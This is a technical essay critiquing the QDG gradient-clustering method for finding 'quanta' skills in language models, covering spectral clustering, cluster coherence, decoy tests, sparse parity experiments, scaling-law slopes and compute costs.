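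In practice, most of QDG's clusters consist of samples with the same answer token. Michaud and colleagues judged that these samples usually had a coherent reason for sharing it. They may well be right, but the derivation implies that many such clusters would form whether or not the samples shared a mechanism.

### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering treats the samples as points in a network, with a link between every two samples whose weight is their similarity. The goal is to divide the points so that heavy links run within groups and light links run between them. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, derives the method in several ways, of which the simplest begins by giving each sample $i$ a number $f_i$. The following sum measures how badly the numbers fit the similarities:

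$$\frac12 \sum_{i,j} \hat C_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

This sum is small when similar samples have similar numbers. Let $d_i = \sum_j \hat C_{ij}$ be the degree of sample $i$, meaning the total weight of its links, and let $D$ be the matrix with these degrees on its diagonal. The sum then equals $f^\top L f$, where $L = D - \hat C$ is the graph Laplacian.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is always zero, and its eigenvector gives every sample the same number, which fits perfectly but doesn't divide the samples. The eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue has the best fit among all vectors of its length whose entries add up to zero. It must therefore contain both positive and negative numbers, and it changes sign where the similarities are weakest, which divides the samples into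 two groups. Further eigenvectors make further divisions. If the samples formed $k$ groups with no similarity between them, $L$ would have exactly $k$ zero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors would be constant within each group.

Choosing the division that cuts the least total weight often just separates a single point from the rest. A better criterion, the normalised cut, compares the weight cut with the total degree of each group. Finding the best normalised cut is computationally intractable in general, so spectral clustering solves an easier version in which the $f_i$ can be any real numbers. The resulting division is not guaranteed to be close to the best cut. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped networks that could be divided in half by cutting two links, but the unnormalised form of the method cuts a number of links that grows with the length of the ladder.

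Michaud and colleagues used the implementation in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, which works with a normalised Laplacian. It is easiest to understand through the matrix

$$P = D^{-1}\hat C$$

whose entries are the probabilities of a random walk. From sample $i$, the walk moves to sample $j$ with a probability proportional to their similarity. The normalised Laplacian is $I - P$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so it has the same eigenvectors as $P$, and its smallest eigenvalues correspond to the largest eigenvalues of $P$. A good cluster is a set of samples that the walk seldom leaves.

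The algorithm computes the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $P$, represents each sample by its $k$ entries in them, and applies k-means to these representations. K-means starts from $k$ centres, usually chosen at random. It assigns each sample to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on the starting centres. Von Luxburg notes that there is no principled reason to use k-means for this step, though almost any method will work if the groups are clear.

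### An example with six samples

Suppose that samples 1 to 3 rely on one skill and samples 4 to 6 on another, and that gradients have a cosine of 0.6 within each group and 0 between the groups. The angular similarities are $1 - \arccos(0.6)/\pi \approx 0.705$ and $1 - \arccos(0)/\pi = 0.5$, so the matrix is

$$\hat C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.705 & 0.705 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.705 & 1 & 0.705 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.705 & 0.705 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.705 & 0.705 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.705 & 1 & 0.705 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.705 & 0.705 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

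Every row adds up to about 3.910, so $P$ is this matrix divided by 3.910. Its first eigenvector is $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 1. The second is $(1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1)$. Multiplying the first row of $P$ by this vector gives

$$\frac{1 + 0.705 + 0.705 - 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5}{3.910} \approx 0.233$$

and the other rows give the same result with the matching sign, so the eigenvalue is 0.233. The remaining four eigenvectors, such as $(1, -1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, only distinguish samples within a group, and they share the eigenvalue $(1 - 0.705)/3.910 \approx 0.0755$. Some implementations ignore each sample's similarity to itself, which changes these eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors.

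With $k = 2$, the algorithm keeps the first two eigenvectors. It describes samples 1 to 3 by the pair $(1, 1)$ and samples 4 to 6 by $(1, -1)$. K-means then separates the two groups easily.

The clustering is correct, but the similarity of 0.5 between unrelated samples makes the groups look much less distinct. A random walk on these similarities crosses to the other group in 38% of its steps. If the weights were the original cosines, the walk would never cross, and the eigenvalues would be 1, 1 and 0.18 (four times), with a large drop after the second.

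### What the 0.5 baseline does in a large sample

Among 10,000 samples, the baseline makes up nearly all the total weight. If a sample is in a cluster of 25, with cosines of 0.6 inside the cluster and 0 outside it, its links within the cluster add up to about 18, and its links to the 9,975 unrelated samples add up to about 4,988. The random walk therefore leaves the cluster in more than 99% of its steps.

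The baseline would be harmless if all the clusters were the same size and the cosines had no noise, because adding a constant to every similarity would then leave the useful eigenvectors unchanged. The baseline matters more when cluster sizes differ. Normalisation divides by the degrees to put large and small clusters on an equal footing, but every sample here has a degree of around 5,000, so the division has almost no effect and the leading eigenvectors of $P$ are nearly the same as those of $\hat C$. Von Luxburg advises against clustering with the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix because several of them can come from one large group while other groups have none.

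Suppose one cluster has 500 samples in two halves, with cosines of 0.6 within each half and 0.4 between them. The eigenvector that splits the halves has an eigenvalue of about 0.0037, while the one that separates a distinct cluster of 25 samples from everything else has an eigenvalue of about 0.0011. The algorithm would therefore divide the large cluster before separating the small one. With plain cosines as weights, the order would be reversed, because the small cluster would have an eigenvalue of 1 and the split within the large one an eigenvalue of about 0.2. So QDG is likely to break common skills into several clusters and merge rare ones, and the theory of quanta predicts a great many rare skills.

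As a simple alternative, von Luxburg recommends linking each sample only to its nearest neighbours. A network that links every pair, as QDG's does, is useful only if distant points have negligible similarity, and the baseline of 0.5 is too high for that. Setting negative cosines to zero and leaving the others unchanged would also remove the baseline. Either change would be easy and would bring the method closer to Michaud and colleagues' stated aim of finding samples whose gradients have non-zero cosine similarity.

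### Choosing the number of clusters

Spectral clustering requires choosing the number of clusters in advance. Michaud and colleagues used 400 for the clusters they displayed, an average of 25 samples each. They gave no derivation for this number and wrote that it was "unclear a priori" which one to use. Changing the number splits or merges clusters, so whether two samples end up together depends partly on an arbitrary setting.

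The theory suggests that no setting would be right for 10,000 tokens. At $\alpha = 0.083$, about 57% of tokens in ordinary text would depend on quanta expected to appear less than once in a random sample of this size. The loss threshold reduces that share, but many samples would probably still share their quantum with few or no others. K-means assigns even these samples to the nearest cluster, so some clusters should be incoherent even if gradients measure mechanisms perfectly.

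A common way to choose $k$ is to look for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues of $P$, which von Luxburg describes as a gap between eigenvalues of the Laplacian. This works well when clusters are distinct but is ambiguous when they overlap. It would suit QDG poorly. Even in the six-sample example, the largest drop comes after the first eigenvalue, from 1 to 0.233, which suggests a single cluster. In a large sample, the eigenvalues roughly follow cluster sizes, so if the sizes follow a power law, the eigenvalues should decline without a clear gap.

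Marks and colleagues chose $k$ by a different rule when they applied spectral clustering to 8,192 samples. They picked the value that gave the most clusters covering more than one context. If $k$ is too small, there are few clusters to count, and if it is too large, many clusters contain only one context. For spectral clustering, they compared samples by the model's activations or by the estimated effects of its components on the prediction. For parameter gradients, they instead applied k-means to compressed gradients.

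This rule makes the choice of $k$ less arbitrary and discourages clusters that come from a single passage. But it ignores whether the samples in a cluster belong together, and it favors splitting a large cluster into smaller ones as long as each still covers two contexts. The rule would select a value of $k$ even if the groups were random. If 8,192 samples, each from a different context, were assigned to groups at random, the number of groups with at least two members would be highest with about 4,600 groups in total.

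Gordon and colleagues determined the number of clusters through their search, while QDG takes the number as an input, set to 400. Their search used conductance, which compares the links leading out of a cluster with those inside it. Because conductance is measured for one cluster at a time, such a search can also leave out samples that fit in no cluster, which k-means cannot do.

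## What the clusters contain

QDG produced 400 clusters from the Pythia samples and 400 from the TinyStories-33M samples. Michaud and colleagues published samples from ten of the 800 clusters, six from Pythia and four from TinyStories, with a short label for each cluster. QDG produces only numbered groups of tokens, so the labels are human descriptions of what the samples seem to have in common.

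### Numbered sequences and line breaks

In Pythia's cluster 50, the answer token continues a numbered sequence. These invented examples follow the same pattern, with the answer token in bold:

- Step 1: Boil the water. Step 2: Add the rice. Step 3: Cover the pan. Step **4**
- Pain scale: 0 = none; 1 = mild; 2 = moderate; **3**
- The tenant must (1) pay the rent, (2) keep quiet at night, (3) water the garden, (4) feed the cat and (**5**

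The published samples include a list of songs, a legal opinion, a scale for grading tooth decay, and program code that counts in hexadecimal from 0x0a to 0x0f, where the digits that change are letters. In a table of contents, item 11 is Chapter 7 and item 12 is Chapter 8. The model predicts the 8, so it has to continue the chapter numbers rather than the item numbers.

This is the most persuasive of the published clusters because its answers vary. Samples with the same answer token tend to have similar gradients whatever the mechanism, but a shared answer token can't explain a group whose answers differ. Similarity between the answer tokens still might, because number tokens may have similar rows in the unembedding table. Ruling this out would require checking where QDG put numbers that the model predicted for other reasons, such as the 7 in "24/7". Michaud and colleagues did not report such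 a check.

Cluster 100 contains line breaks in text with a limited line length. In this invented example, the answer token is the newline after "puts":

```
The ferry leaves the north pier at
nine each morning and returns before
dark, unless the harbour master puts
```

The sentence is incomplete, so a line break can't be predicted from grammar, but the last line is already as long as the longest one above it. In the interview *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud said that the model has to count the lengths of earlier lines to predict such line breaks.

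The published samples only partly support this. One is the standard notice for the GNU General Public License at the top of a program. The model predicts a line break after 61 characters, although the longest line shown has 70 and the notice's next word, "but", would still have fitted. Pythia almost certainly saw this notice many times in training, so memory explains the prediction better than counting does. Another sample is a passage in capitals about quadratic regression. Its earlier lines have 14 to about 32 characters, and the predicted break follows a line of 32, which fits a length limit. Both samples have a similar layout and a line break as the answer, but the model may have predicted them in different ways.

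### Punctuation, dates and stories

The other published clusters mostly have a single answer token each. The examples in this table are again invented.

| Cluster | Context | Answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 146: comma after the day of the month | The bridge opened on May 14 | , |
| Pythia 269: "s" after the first year of a decade | The mill closed in the 1970 | s |
| Pythia 278: colon after a CSS property | .menu { margin | : |
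| Pythia 292: separator in a web address | Download the form at https | :// |
| TinyStories 11: noun from earlier in the story | Ben saw a kite in a tree. He climbed up to get the | kite |
| TinyStories 31: "time" after "Once upon a" | Once upon a | time |
| TinyStories 75: comma after a time phrase | The next morning | , |
| TinyStories 77: opening of a quotation | Mia smiled and said, | " |

CSS is the language that sets the layout and colours of web pages. In the interview, Michaud mentioned two more Pythia clusters, one for the "t" in "don't" and one for the comma after "However".

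Cluster 31 provides no evidence that QDG can find skills. Many TinyStories documents begin with "Once upon a time", so the published samples repeat the same text and have identical gradients, and almost any clustering method would group them together.

Michaud and colleagues noted that cluster 11 is more interesting because its answers vary. They include "door", "wagon" and "letter", along with the first pieces of "sunflower" and "swans". The cluster resembles induction because the model repeats something from earlier in the text. This suggests that QDG can sometimes group such samples, despite its trouble with induction in Pythia.

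QDG may instead have merely grouped nouns that follow words like "the" or "his", as all the nouns in the published samples do. Most of the group would still fit the label, because the loss limit had already removed nouns that the model could not predict well, and a model can seldom predict a noun after "the" that well unless the story has already mentioned it.

### Overall quality

Michaud and colleagues wrote that "many, though not all" of the clusters showed some coherent behaviour. They inspected clusters by hand and judged that samples with the same answer usually shared it for a coherent reason. They also showed part of the similarity matrix, in which clusters appear as bright blocks, and warned that not all clusters were as distinct as those. They did not report what share of the 400 clusters was coherent, or what rule they used to judge coherence.

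Michaud's later comments are also imprecise. In the interview, Michaud called some clusters "junk". Michaud also spoke of ending up with "maybe" 200 clusters of model behaviour, but this was a passing remark about how researchers might use the results, not a count. In a December 2023 talk, Michaud said not all the clusters were meaningful and some were "suggestive".

In a January 2026 essay on quanta, Michaud himself writes that the published examples were cherry-picked, that some clusters are incoherent, and that most of the rest show simpler patterns. A typical cluster is therefore more likely to contain something like the comma after "However" than the continuation of a numbered list.

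Selection can also make individual clusters look purer than they are. Suppose each of 400 clusters had 25 samples, 15 of which fitted some pattern. If a researcher drew five samples at random from each cluster, all five would fit the pattern in about 6% of clusters. Those 23 or so clusters would be enough to fill several figures with examples that all fit. Michaud and colleagues showed only a handful of samples from each cluster, so readers can't tell how well the labels fit the rest.

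### Comparing with simpler groupings

People are good at finding something in common among a set of texts, especially when they choose the description after reading them. The clusters therefore show that gradients contribute something only if they are more coherent than groups a simpler method could produce from the same samples.

The alternative that takes the least compute is to group samples by their answer token, which requires no gradients. This would reproduce cluster 292 almost exactly, since "://" rarely occurs outside web addresses. But it would merge Pythia's cluster for commas after dates with its cluster for commas after "However", along with every other comma in the sample. It would also split cluster 50 into a separate group for each number.

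A slightly stronger alternative is to group by the answer token and the token just before it. This would recover the commas after "However" and the "t" in "don't". It would have more trouble with the commas after dates, because the token before the comma is a number that varies and the month comes earlier. It would also split the CSS cluster by property, separating "width" from "padding". So some of the published clusters contain structure that these simple rules miss, but nobody has reported how many of the 400 do.

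Clustering activations can also separate uses of a single token by context, as QDG does with commas. This method applies k-means to the model's internal vector at each position and doesn't require computing gradients. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it produced several clusters for the word "in", including one for uses after a verb, one for uses in medical text, and one for uses at the start of a sentence. Activation clusters tend to group positions by the most recent token, whereas QDG tends to group them by the next token.

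Text embeddings, a different kind of baseline, are vectors from a separate model that represent the content of a passage. They contain no information about how Pythia makes its predictions, so if their clusters looked as coherent as QDG's, the coherence of QDG's clusters could come entirely from regularities in the text.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, compared activations with text embeddings as a basis for choosing training data. They averaged a model's activations over each of 50,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most, and treated the two ends of each direction as skills. They then trained the model further on the solutions that scored highest for the most promising skill. With 1,000 solutions, Llama3-8B averaged 39.6% on three mathematics tests,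 against 37.8% after training on a random selection. With 10,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 57.8%, against 52.0%.

For the embedding baseline, Kang and colleagues encoded the same solutions with a standard text-embedding model and used k-means to divide them into either two or eight clusters. They trained Llama3-8B on each cluster in turn, and no cluster beat a random selection of similar size by as much as 1% on average. They concluded that the useful patterns were present in the activations but not in the text embeddings.

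The comparison is suggestive, but it changed both the grouping method and the vectors, and k-means might have done no better on activations. The researchers could also pick the best of 20 skills for Llama3-8B, but had only ten embedding clusters to try. A group of solutions can be useful for training without looking coherent to a reader, and vice versa. The experiment used whole solutions, often thousands of tokens long, so it gives little evidence of how embeddings would compare with QDG on single tokens.

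### Decoys and a blind judge

A judge who knows which groups are real clusters may look harder for a pattern in them. The Qwen experiment included a decoy test, which prevents this by hiding which groups are real.

The experimenter collected about 25 million activations from one layer of the model as it processed text from The Pile. K-means divided them into 64 clusters, and repeated splitting raised the number to 2,048. In each trial, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given two sets of 20 snippets and had to pick the set that came from a single cluster. The snippets in the other set came from 20 different clusters. Each snippet showed a marked token with up to 25 tokens on either side.

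The judge was right in about 97% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. There were 500 trials for each number of clusters, so chance has little effect on that figure. Accuracy was already close to its maximum with 64 clusters and rose only slightly with more.

The score was high partly because the task was easy. If a cluster consisted entirely of the word "in", the judge would compare 20 snippets with the same marked word against 20 with a mixture of words. Grouping tokens by spelling alone would probably score just as well. The 20 snippets from each cluster were also the ones closest to its centre. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidates, so the test covered only roughly the most typical 0.01%.

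The same selection undermines the experiment's comparison with features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The judge scored only about 79% on these features, but each had only about 39 candidate snippets, so the 20 selected included weak examples as well as typical ones.

A decoy test for QDG would need harder decoys. For the cluster of commas after dates, the decoys should be other commas that the model predicted with similar confidence. For cluster 50, they should be numbers that don't continue a sequence. The judge should see random members of each cluster, and the test should cover all 400 clusters instead of a selected few. Running the same test on groups formed by answer token, by activations and by text embeddings would show whether clustering by gradients works better than those methods.

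Such a test could also supply the missing figure for the share of clusters that are coherent, if each cluster had enough trials. A judge who guessed would be right five times in a row for about one cluster in 32, so about 12 of 400 random groups would pass a five-trial test. With ten trials each, fewer than one would be expected to pass.

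## Testing the method on known skills and predicted cluster sizes

Nobody has a list of a language model's real skills, so readers can judge whether a cluster looks coherent but can't check it against those skills. Michaud and colleagues also ran QDG on an artificial task whose skills they had defined. For the Pythia model, they compared the cluster sizes with those their theory predicts.

### Multitask sparse parity

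The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. In multitask sparse parity, each input consists of control bits followed by task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position determines the subtask. Each subtask has its own fixed set of positions among the task bits, and the right answer is the parity of the bits at those positions. The network has to learn each subtask's positions from examples.

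Suppose there are three subtasks and six task bits. Subtask 2 uses positions 2, 4 and 6, and subtask 3 uses positions 1, 3 and 6. One possible input is

$$\underbrace{0\;1\;0}_{\text{control bits}}\quad\underbrace{1\;1\;0\;1\;0\;0}_{\text{task bits}}$$

The second control bit is 1, so the answer depends on task bits 2, 4 and 6. These are 1, 1 and 0, which contain two ones, so the answer is 0. If the control bits were 001, the relevant task bits would be 1, 0 and 0, and the answer would be 1.

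The task fits the theory's assumptions closely. Every sample is monogenic, and knowing two of the three relevant bits gives no information about the parity, so a partial solution does no better than guessing. The experimenter also sets the subtask frequencies, with subtask $i$'s share of the inputs proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

In their main experiments, Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits, three relevant positions per subtask and $\alpha = 0.4$. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. They learned the subtasks one by one, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, while the mean loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law.

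*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) reproduces this behaviour in a model simple enough to solve on paper. In the model, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters. As either parameter grows, the other grows faster, so learning starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off. The time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, and the scaling exponents are the same as in the 2023 theory. After one constant was fitted to a network trained on a single subtask, the model could predict when a network trained on five subtasks would learn each of them. But the parity functions are built into the model, so it doesn't explain how a network learns which bits matter.

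### Where the exponents disagree

Some of the exponents that Michaud and colleagues measured on the parity task differed from the predictions. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the predicted exponent for the fall in loss with training steps was 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. They attributed the difference to the network learning rare subtasks faster than expected. The number of steps needed to learn a subtask with frequency $p_k$ was proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$.

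This explains less than half of the gap, because putting 0.81 into the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. The finite list of subtasks may account for some of the rest. The theory assumes an endless tail of rarer quanta, but here the loss approaches zero once the network has learned all 500 subtasks, which makes the curve steeper towards the end.

When Michaud and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the parameter exponent was lower than $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and higher when it was large. The data exponent was well above the prediction for small $\alpha$. They suspected that early stopping was responsible, since they recorded each network at its lowest test loss, before it had learned every subtask it could. The number of subtasks learned, including those learned after that point, grew with the amount of data roughly as predicted.

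These misfits affect the test on Pythia, which uses a loss exponent to estimate the frequencies of skills. That estimate is only approximate even on a task with quanta built in.

### QDG on the parity task

For the QDG experiment, Michaud and colleagues used a network with 500 hidden neurons and again used 500 subtasks and $\alpha = 0.4$. They drew 10,000 inputs on which the network's loss was close to zero, computed gradients for all its parameters, and clustered these gradients as they had for Pythia. On average, gradients from the same subtask were more similar than gradients from different subtasks.

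This is evidence in QDG's favour, because most of the extra gradient similarity within a subtask must come from the hidden layer, where the network does its computation. The answers don't explain it, since two inputs from the same subtask are no more likely to share an answer than two from different subtasks. The inputs explain little of it. Their task bits are random, so any two inputs have about 25 active task bits in common, and belonging to the same subtask adds only one more shared bit, the control bit.

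The answers can still interfere with the clustering. With only two possible answers, the output errors of two inputs point in exactly opposite directions whenever their answers differ. This happens for about half of pairs within each subtask, so QDG may split a subtask by answer. Counting how often the clusters matched the known subtasks would have been the most direct check, but Michaud and colleagues reported only the similarities and the cluster sizes.

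Cluster sizes shrank less steeply with rank than the planted frequencies predicted. On a log-log plot of cluster size against rank, with the largest cluster first, the measured slope was about −1.1, compared with the expected −1.4. A slope of −1.1 means that sizes shrink by a factor of about 160 between rank 1 and rank 100, rather than the factor of about 630 implied by the planted frequencies.

The direction of the error fits QDG's tendency to split common skills and merge rare ones, which makes the cluster sizes more equal and flattens the line.

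### The prediction for Pythia

Under the theory, Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that the model uses its $k$-th most common quantum with a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.083}$. If each cluster corresponds to one quantum and its size reflects how often the model uses that quantum, a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08.

Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They considered this compatible with the prediction, given the method's uncertainty, and said they were encouraged.

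The range of ranks is also a problem. Even if the loss filter left only tokens that depend on the 1,000 most common quanta, the theory's frequencies would give about 12 tokens for the quantum at rank 100 and one for the quantum at rank 1,000. Over much of this range, there are too few tokens per quantum to measure each quantum's size from the clusters.

### Reading the slope from an envelope

To get the slope, Michaud and colleagues ran the clustering with many different numbers of clusters and plotted a rank-size curve for each, rather than using the 400 clusters described earlier, which could not include a cluster of rank 1,000. A single curve has no clear slope, because it sags in the middle and drops steeply near its last rank, and its shape depends on the number of clusters. Together, though, the curves have a fairly straight outer edge, called the envelope, and Michaud and colleagues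 measured the slope of that edge.

An envelope can have a slope near −1 even if the data contain no power law. Suppose an algorithm divides 10,000 samples into clusters of equal size. With 100 clusters, each has 100 samples, and the curve is a flat line that ends at rank 100. With 1,000 clusters, each has 10 samples, and the line ends at rank 1,000. The ends of these lines all lie on the curve

$$\text{size} = \frac{10{,}000}{\text{rank}}$$

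which has a slope of exactly −1.

The clusters don't have to be equal for this to happen. Let $M$ be the number of samples and $K$ the number of clusters, and suppose that cluster sizes relative to the average always follow the same pattern $g$. The size at rank $r$ is then

$$s_K(r) = \frac{M}{K}\,g\!\left(\frac{r}{K}\right)$$

Substituting $u = r/K$ turns this into $\frac{M}{r}\,u\,g(u)$. The envelope is the maximum over all $K$, or equivalently over all $u$. Since the maximum of $u\,g(u)$ is a constant, the envelope is proportional to $1/r$ for any pattern $g$.

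The slope differs from −1 only if the relative sizes change as the number of clusters grows, for example because some groups stay whole while others keep splitting. Pythia's slope was −1.24, so the relative sizes did change to some extent. But the predicted slope of −1.08 is very close to the slope the envelope would have without any power law, so a result near the prediction would have been weak evidence.

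This effect could also help explain the parity result, where the measured slope was closer to −1 than the planted one. If the same bias affects Pythia, the true slope is steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction. If the error is as large as on the parity task, the true slope is about −1.54, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.54. This estimate is rough, because the bias may differ in size between networks and Pythia's gradients are noisier.

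### A toy model of the clustering error

Michaud and colleagues used artificial gradients to estimate the uncertainty of the slope. They created 1,000 subtasks and gave subtask $i$ $1000/i^{s}$ tokens, rounded down, where $s$ is the exponent they chose. At $s = 1$ this gives about 7,000 tokens in total, with 1,000 in the largest subtask and one in each of the 500 smallest.

Each subtask had a centre, a random vector whose entries came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. To make a token's gradient, they added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of its subtask's centre. They then computed cosine similarities between the gradients, added 1 to each so that none was negative, and applied spectral clustering.

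They tried vectors with 30, 100 and 1,000 dimensions and noise levels of 0, 0.5 and 2. The curves looked most like Pythia's with 1,000 dimensions and a noise level of 2, which reproduced both the sag and the steep drop at the end. With these settings, the expected cosine between two gradients from the same subtask is about

$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2$$

while cosines between different subtasks are typically within about 0.03 of zero. The groups are therefore easy to distinguish pair by pair, but the baseline of 1 still makes up most of every similarity.

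With the same settings, Michaud and colleagues planted eight exponents from 0.8 to 1.5 and measured the slope of the envelope each time. The slope clearly tracked the planted exponent, so the envelope carries some information about the true frequencies. The typical error was about 0.2.

Michaud and colleagues described 0.2 as a minimum for the real uncertainty, and the true figure is probably higher. The toy model gives every subtask the same amount of noise and an unrelated centre, whereas real gradients also tend to be similar when samples share an answer token. They also chose the settings by comparing curves for a planted exponent of 1, close to the value they expected for Pythia. Even on the parity task, where every sample belongs to exactly one known subtask, the error was about 0.3.

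### What the measurement allows

Even with an error of only 0.2, the slope could be anywhere from −1.04 to −1.44, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would require about 34 million times as many quanta at $\alpha = 0.04$, but only about five times as many at $\alpha = 0.44$.

The predicted slope is also uncertain, because the exponent of 0.083 comes from a fit to the whole mean loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit can make the estimated exponent less than half its true size. Doubling the Pythia exponent would change the predicted slope to about −1.17.

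Fits with a separate term for the irreducible loss give larger exponents. For an infinitely large model, the softened quanta formula that Xu and colleagues fitted has a data exponent of 0.125, which implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.14 and a slope of −1.14. That fit estimates an irreducible loss of only 0.31 nats, but their largest model still had a loss of about 3.35 nats when trained on 100 million tokens, so the exponent depends on a long extrapolation. The parameter exponent of 0.252 for the standard transformer in *Olmo Hybrid* would predict a slope of −1.25, almost exactly the slope QDG produced.

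That last match is weak evidence for the theory, because the models and training data were different and the measurement is compatible with every one of these exponents. The measurement is evidence against a very steep decline in cluster sizes, but it barely tests the link between cluster sizes and the scaling of the loss.

### Cluster sizes and use frequencies

Even a more precise clustering method would not directly measure how often each skill is used, because the loss and induction filters make the 10,000 tokens an unrepresentative sample of text. A skill that usually determines the exact token, such as completing "://", will appear in the sample far more often than an equally common skill that only narrows the options.

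If a fraction $f_k$ of the tokens that rely on quantum $k$ pass the filter, a perfect clustering would produce sizes proportional to $p_k f_k$. The slope would match that of $p_k$ only if $f_k$ did not change systematically with rank. If the fraction fell by 31% between rank 100 and rank 1,000, for example from 10% to 6.9%, the slope would become steeper by 0.16, which is the whole difference between the predicted and measured values.

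Rarer skills may well pass the filter less often, since a small model has probably learned them less thoroughly. But the trend could be the opposite, because some common skills, such as keeping track of grammar, rarely determine a single token. Researchers could estimate the filter's effect by repeating QDG with several loss thresholds and checking whether the slope changes.

### Power laws without a power law in the data

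The test also assumes that power-law frequencies cause power-law loss. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that loss can follow a power law without them. They trained small transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links placed at random. At each step, the walk moved to a randomly chosen neighbour, and the transformer had to predict which one. The points all had similar numbers of links, so how often the walk visited each point or used each link did not follow a power law.

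The loss nevertheless followed a power law in both model size and data. The power-law fits had about a seventh of the error of the best exponential fits when model size varied, and about one twenty-fourth when the amount of data varied. In Hutter's memorising model, by contrast, a finite set of equally common features gives exponential decay. The difference may be that Hutter's learner masters a feature completely after one example, while a model of a random walk can keep improving its estimates of the same probabilities. This gradual improvement is hard to describe as a list of skills that a network either has or lacks.

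*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also explains scaling without quanta, by relating the decline in loss to two statistical properties of text. However, the exponents for the random walks were about 1.0 for parameters and 0.75 for data, much larger than the 0.25 and 0.21 for the transformer in *Olmo Hybrid*. A long tail of rare skills could still explain why language models improve so much more slowly.

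## What the method costs and how to reduce it

QDG uses most of its computing resources to compute, store and compare the gradients. A per-token gradient for the Pythia model has about 19 million entries, which take up 76 megabytes (MB) at four bytes each, so 10,000 gradients take up 760 gigabytes (GB). The similarity matrix has 100 million entries and takes up only 0.4 GB.

Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on a single Nvidia A100 processor with 80 GB of memory, enough for about 1,000 gradients. With that limit, a program has to compare the gradients in blocks. For example, it could divide the samples into 25 blocks of 400, with the gradients for each block taking up 30 GB. It would hold each block in memory in turn, bring in the later blocks one at a time, and fill in the matching parts of the matrix. It would load or recompute each gradient 13 times on average.

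Michaud and colleagues computed the similarity matrix only a handful of times, and it took "a few hours". The dot products need about $2 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, which would take less than two minutes at the A100's top speed for 32-bit numbers, so most of the time probably went into computing the gradients and moving them in and out of memory. Once the matrix exists, trying another number of clusters takes little computation, but changing the loss limit or the choice of parameters requires repeating much of the work.

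### Larger models and larger samples

The table shows how the costs grow with the number of parameters in the gradient, $N$, and the number of samples, $M$. It assumes four bytes per number and gives only the order of magnitude for the eigenvectors.

| | Grows with | Pythia, 10,000 samples | Pythia, 100,000 samples | 10 billion parameters, 10,000 samples | 10 billion parameters, 100,000 samples |
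|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | $N$ | 76 MB | 76 MB | 40 GB | 40 GB |
| All gradients | $MN$ | 760 GB | 7,600 GB | 400,000 GB | 4,000,000 GB |
| Operations for dot products | $M^2N$ | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Similarity matrix | $M^2$ | 0.4 GB | 40 GB | 0.4 GB | 40 GB |
| Operations for all eigenvectors | $M^3$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{15}$ |

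Computing the gradients takes more compute and memory for a larger model, but the clustering step stays the same. With 10 billion parameters, the weights and a single gradient would fill the A100's memory. If the original run took three hours and the time grew in proportion to $N$, the same run at this size would take about nine weeks.

Clustering a larger sample also takes more computation. Spectral clustering needs only the $k$ leading eigenvectors, which iterative methods can find in roughly $M^2k$ operations for a sample of size $M$. But keeping the average cluster size at 25 means increasing $k$ in proportion to $M$, so the number of operations still grows with the cube of the sample size.

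At $\alpha = 0.083$, drawing 100,000 random tokens instead of 10,000 would raise the number of quanta with at least ten expected examples from about 56 to about 475. Getting ten examples of each of the 10,000 most common quanta would take about 2.7 million tokens. Their similarity matrix would take up 29,000 GB, so an inventory that long is impractical for any method that stores the full matrix.

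### Random projection

Marks and colleagues compressed the gradients of 100,000 samples to 30,000 numbers each before clustering them. The compressed version of a gradient $g$ is $R^\top g$, where $R$ is a random matrix with one row per parameter and 30,000 columns. Each entry of $R$ is non-zero with probability 32/30,000, and a non-zero entry is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each entry of the gradient is therefore randomly added to or subtracted from about 32 of the 30,000 numbers.

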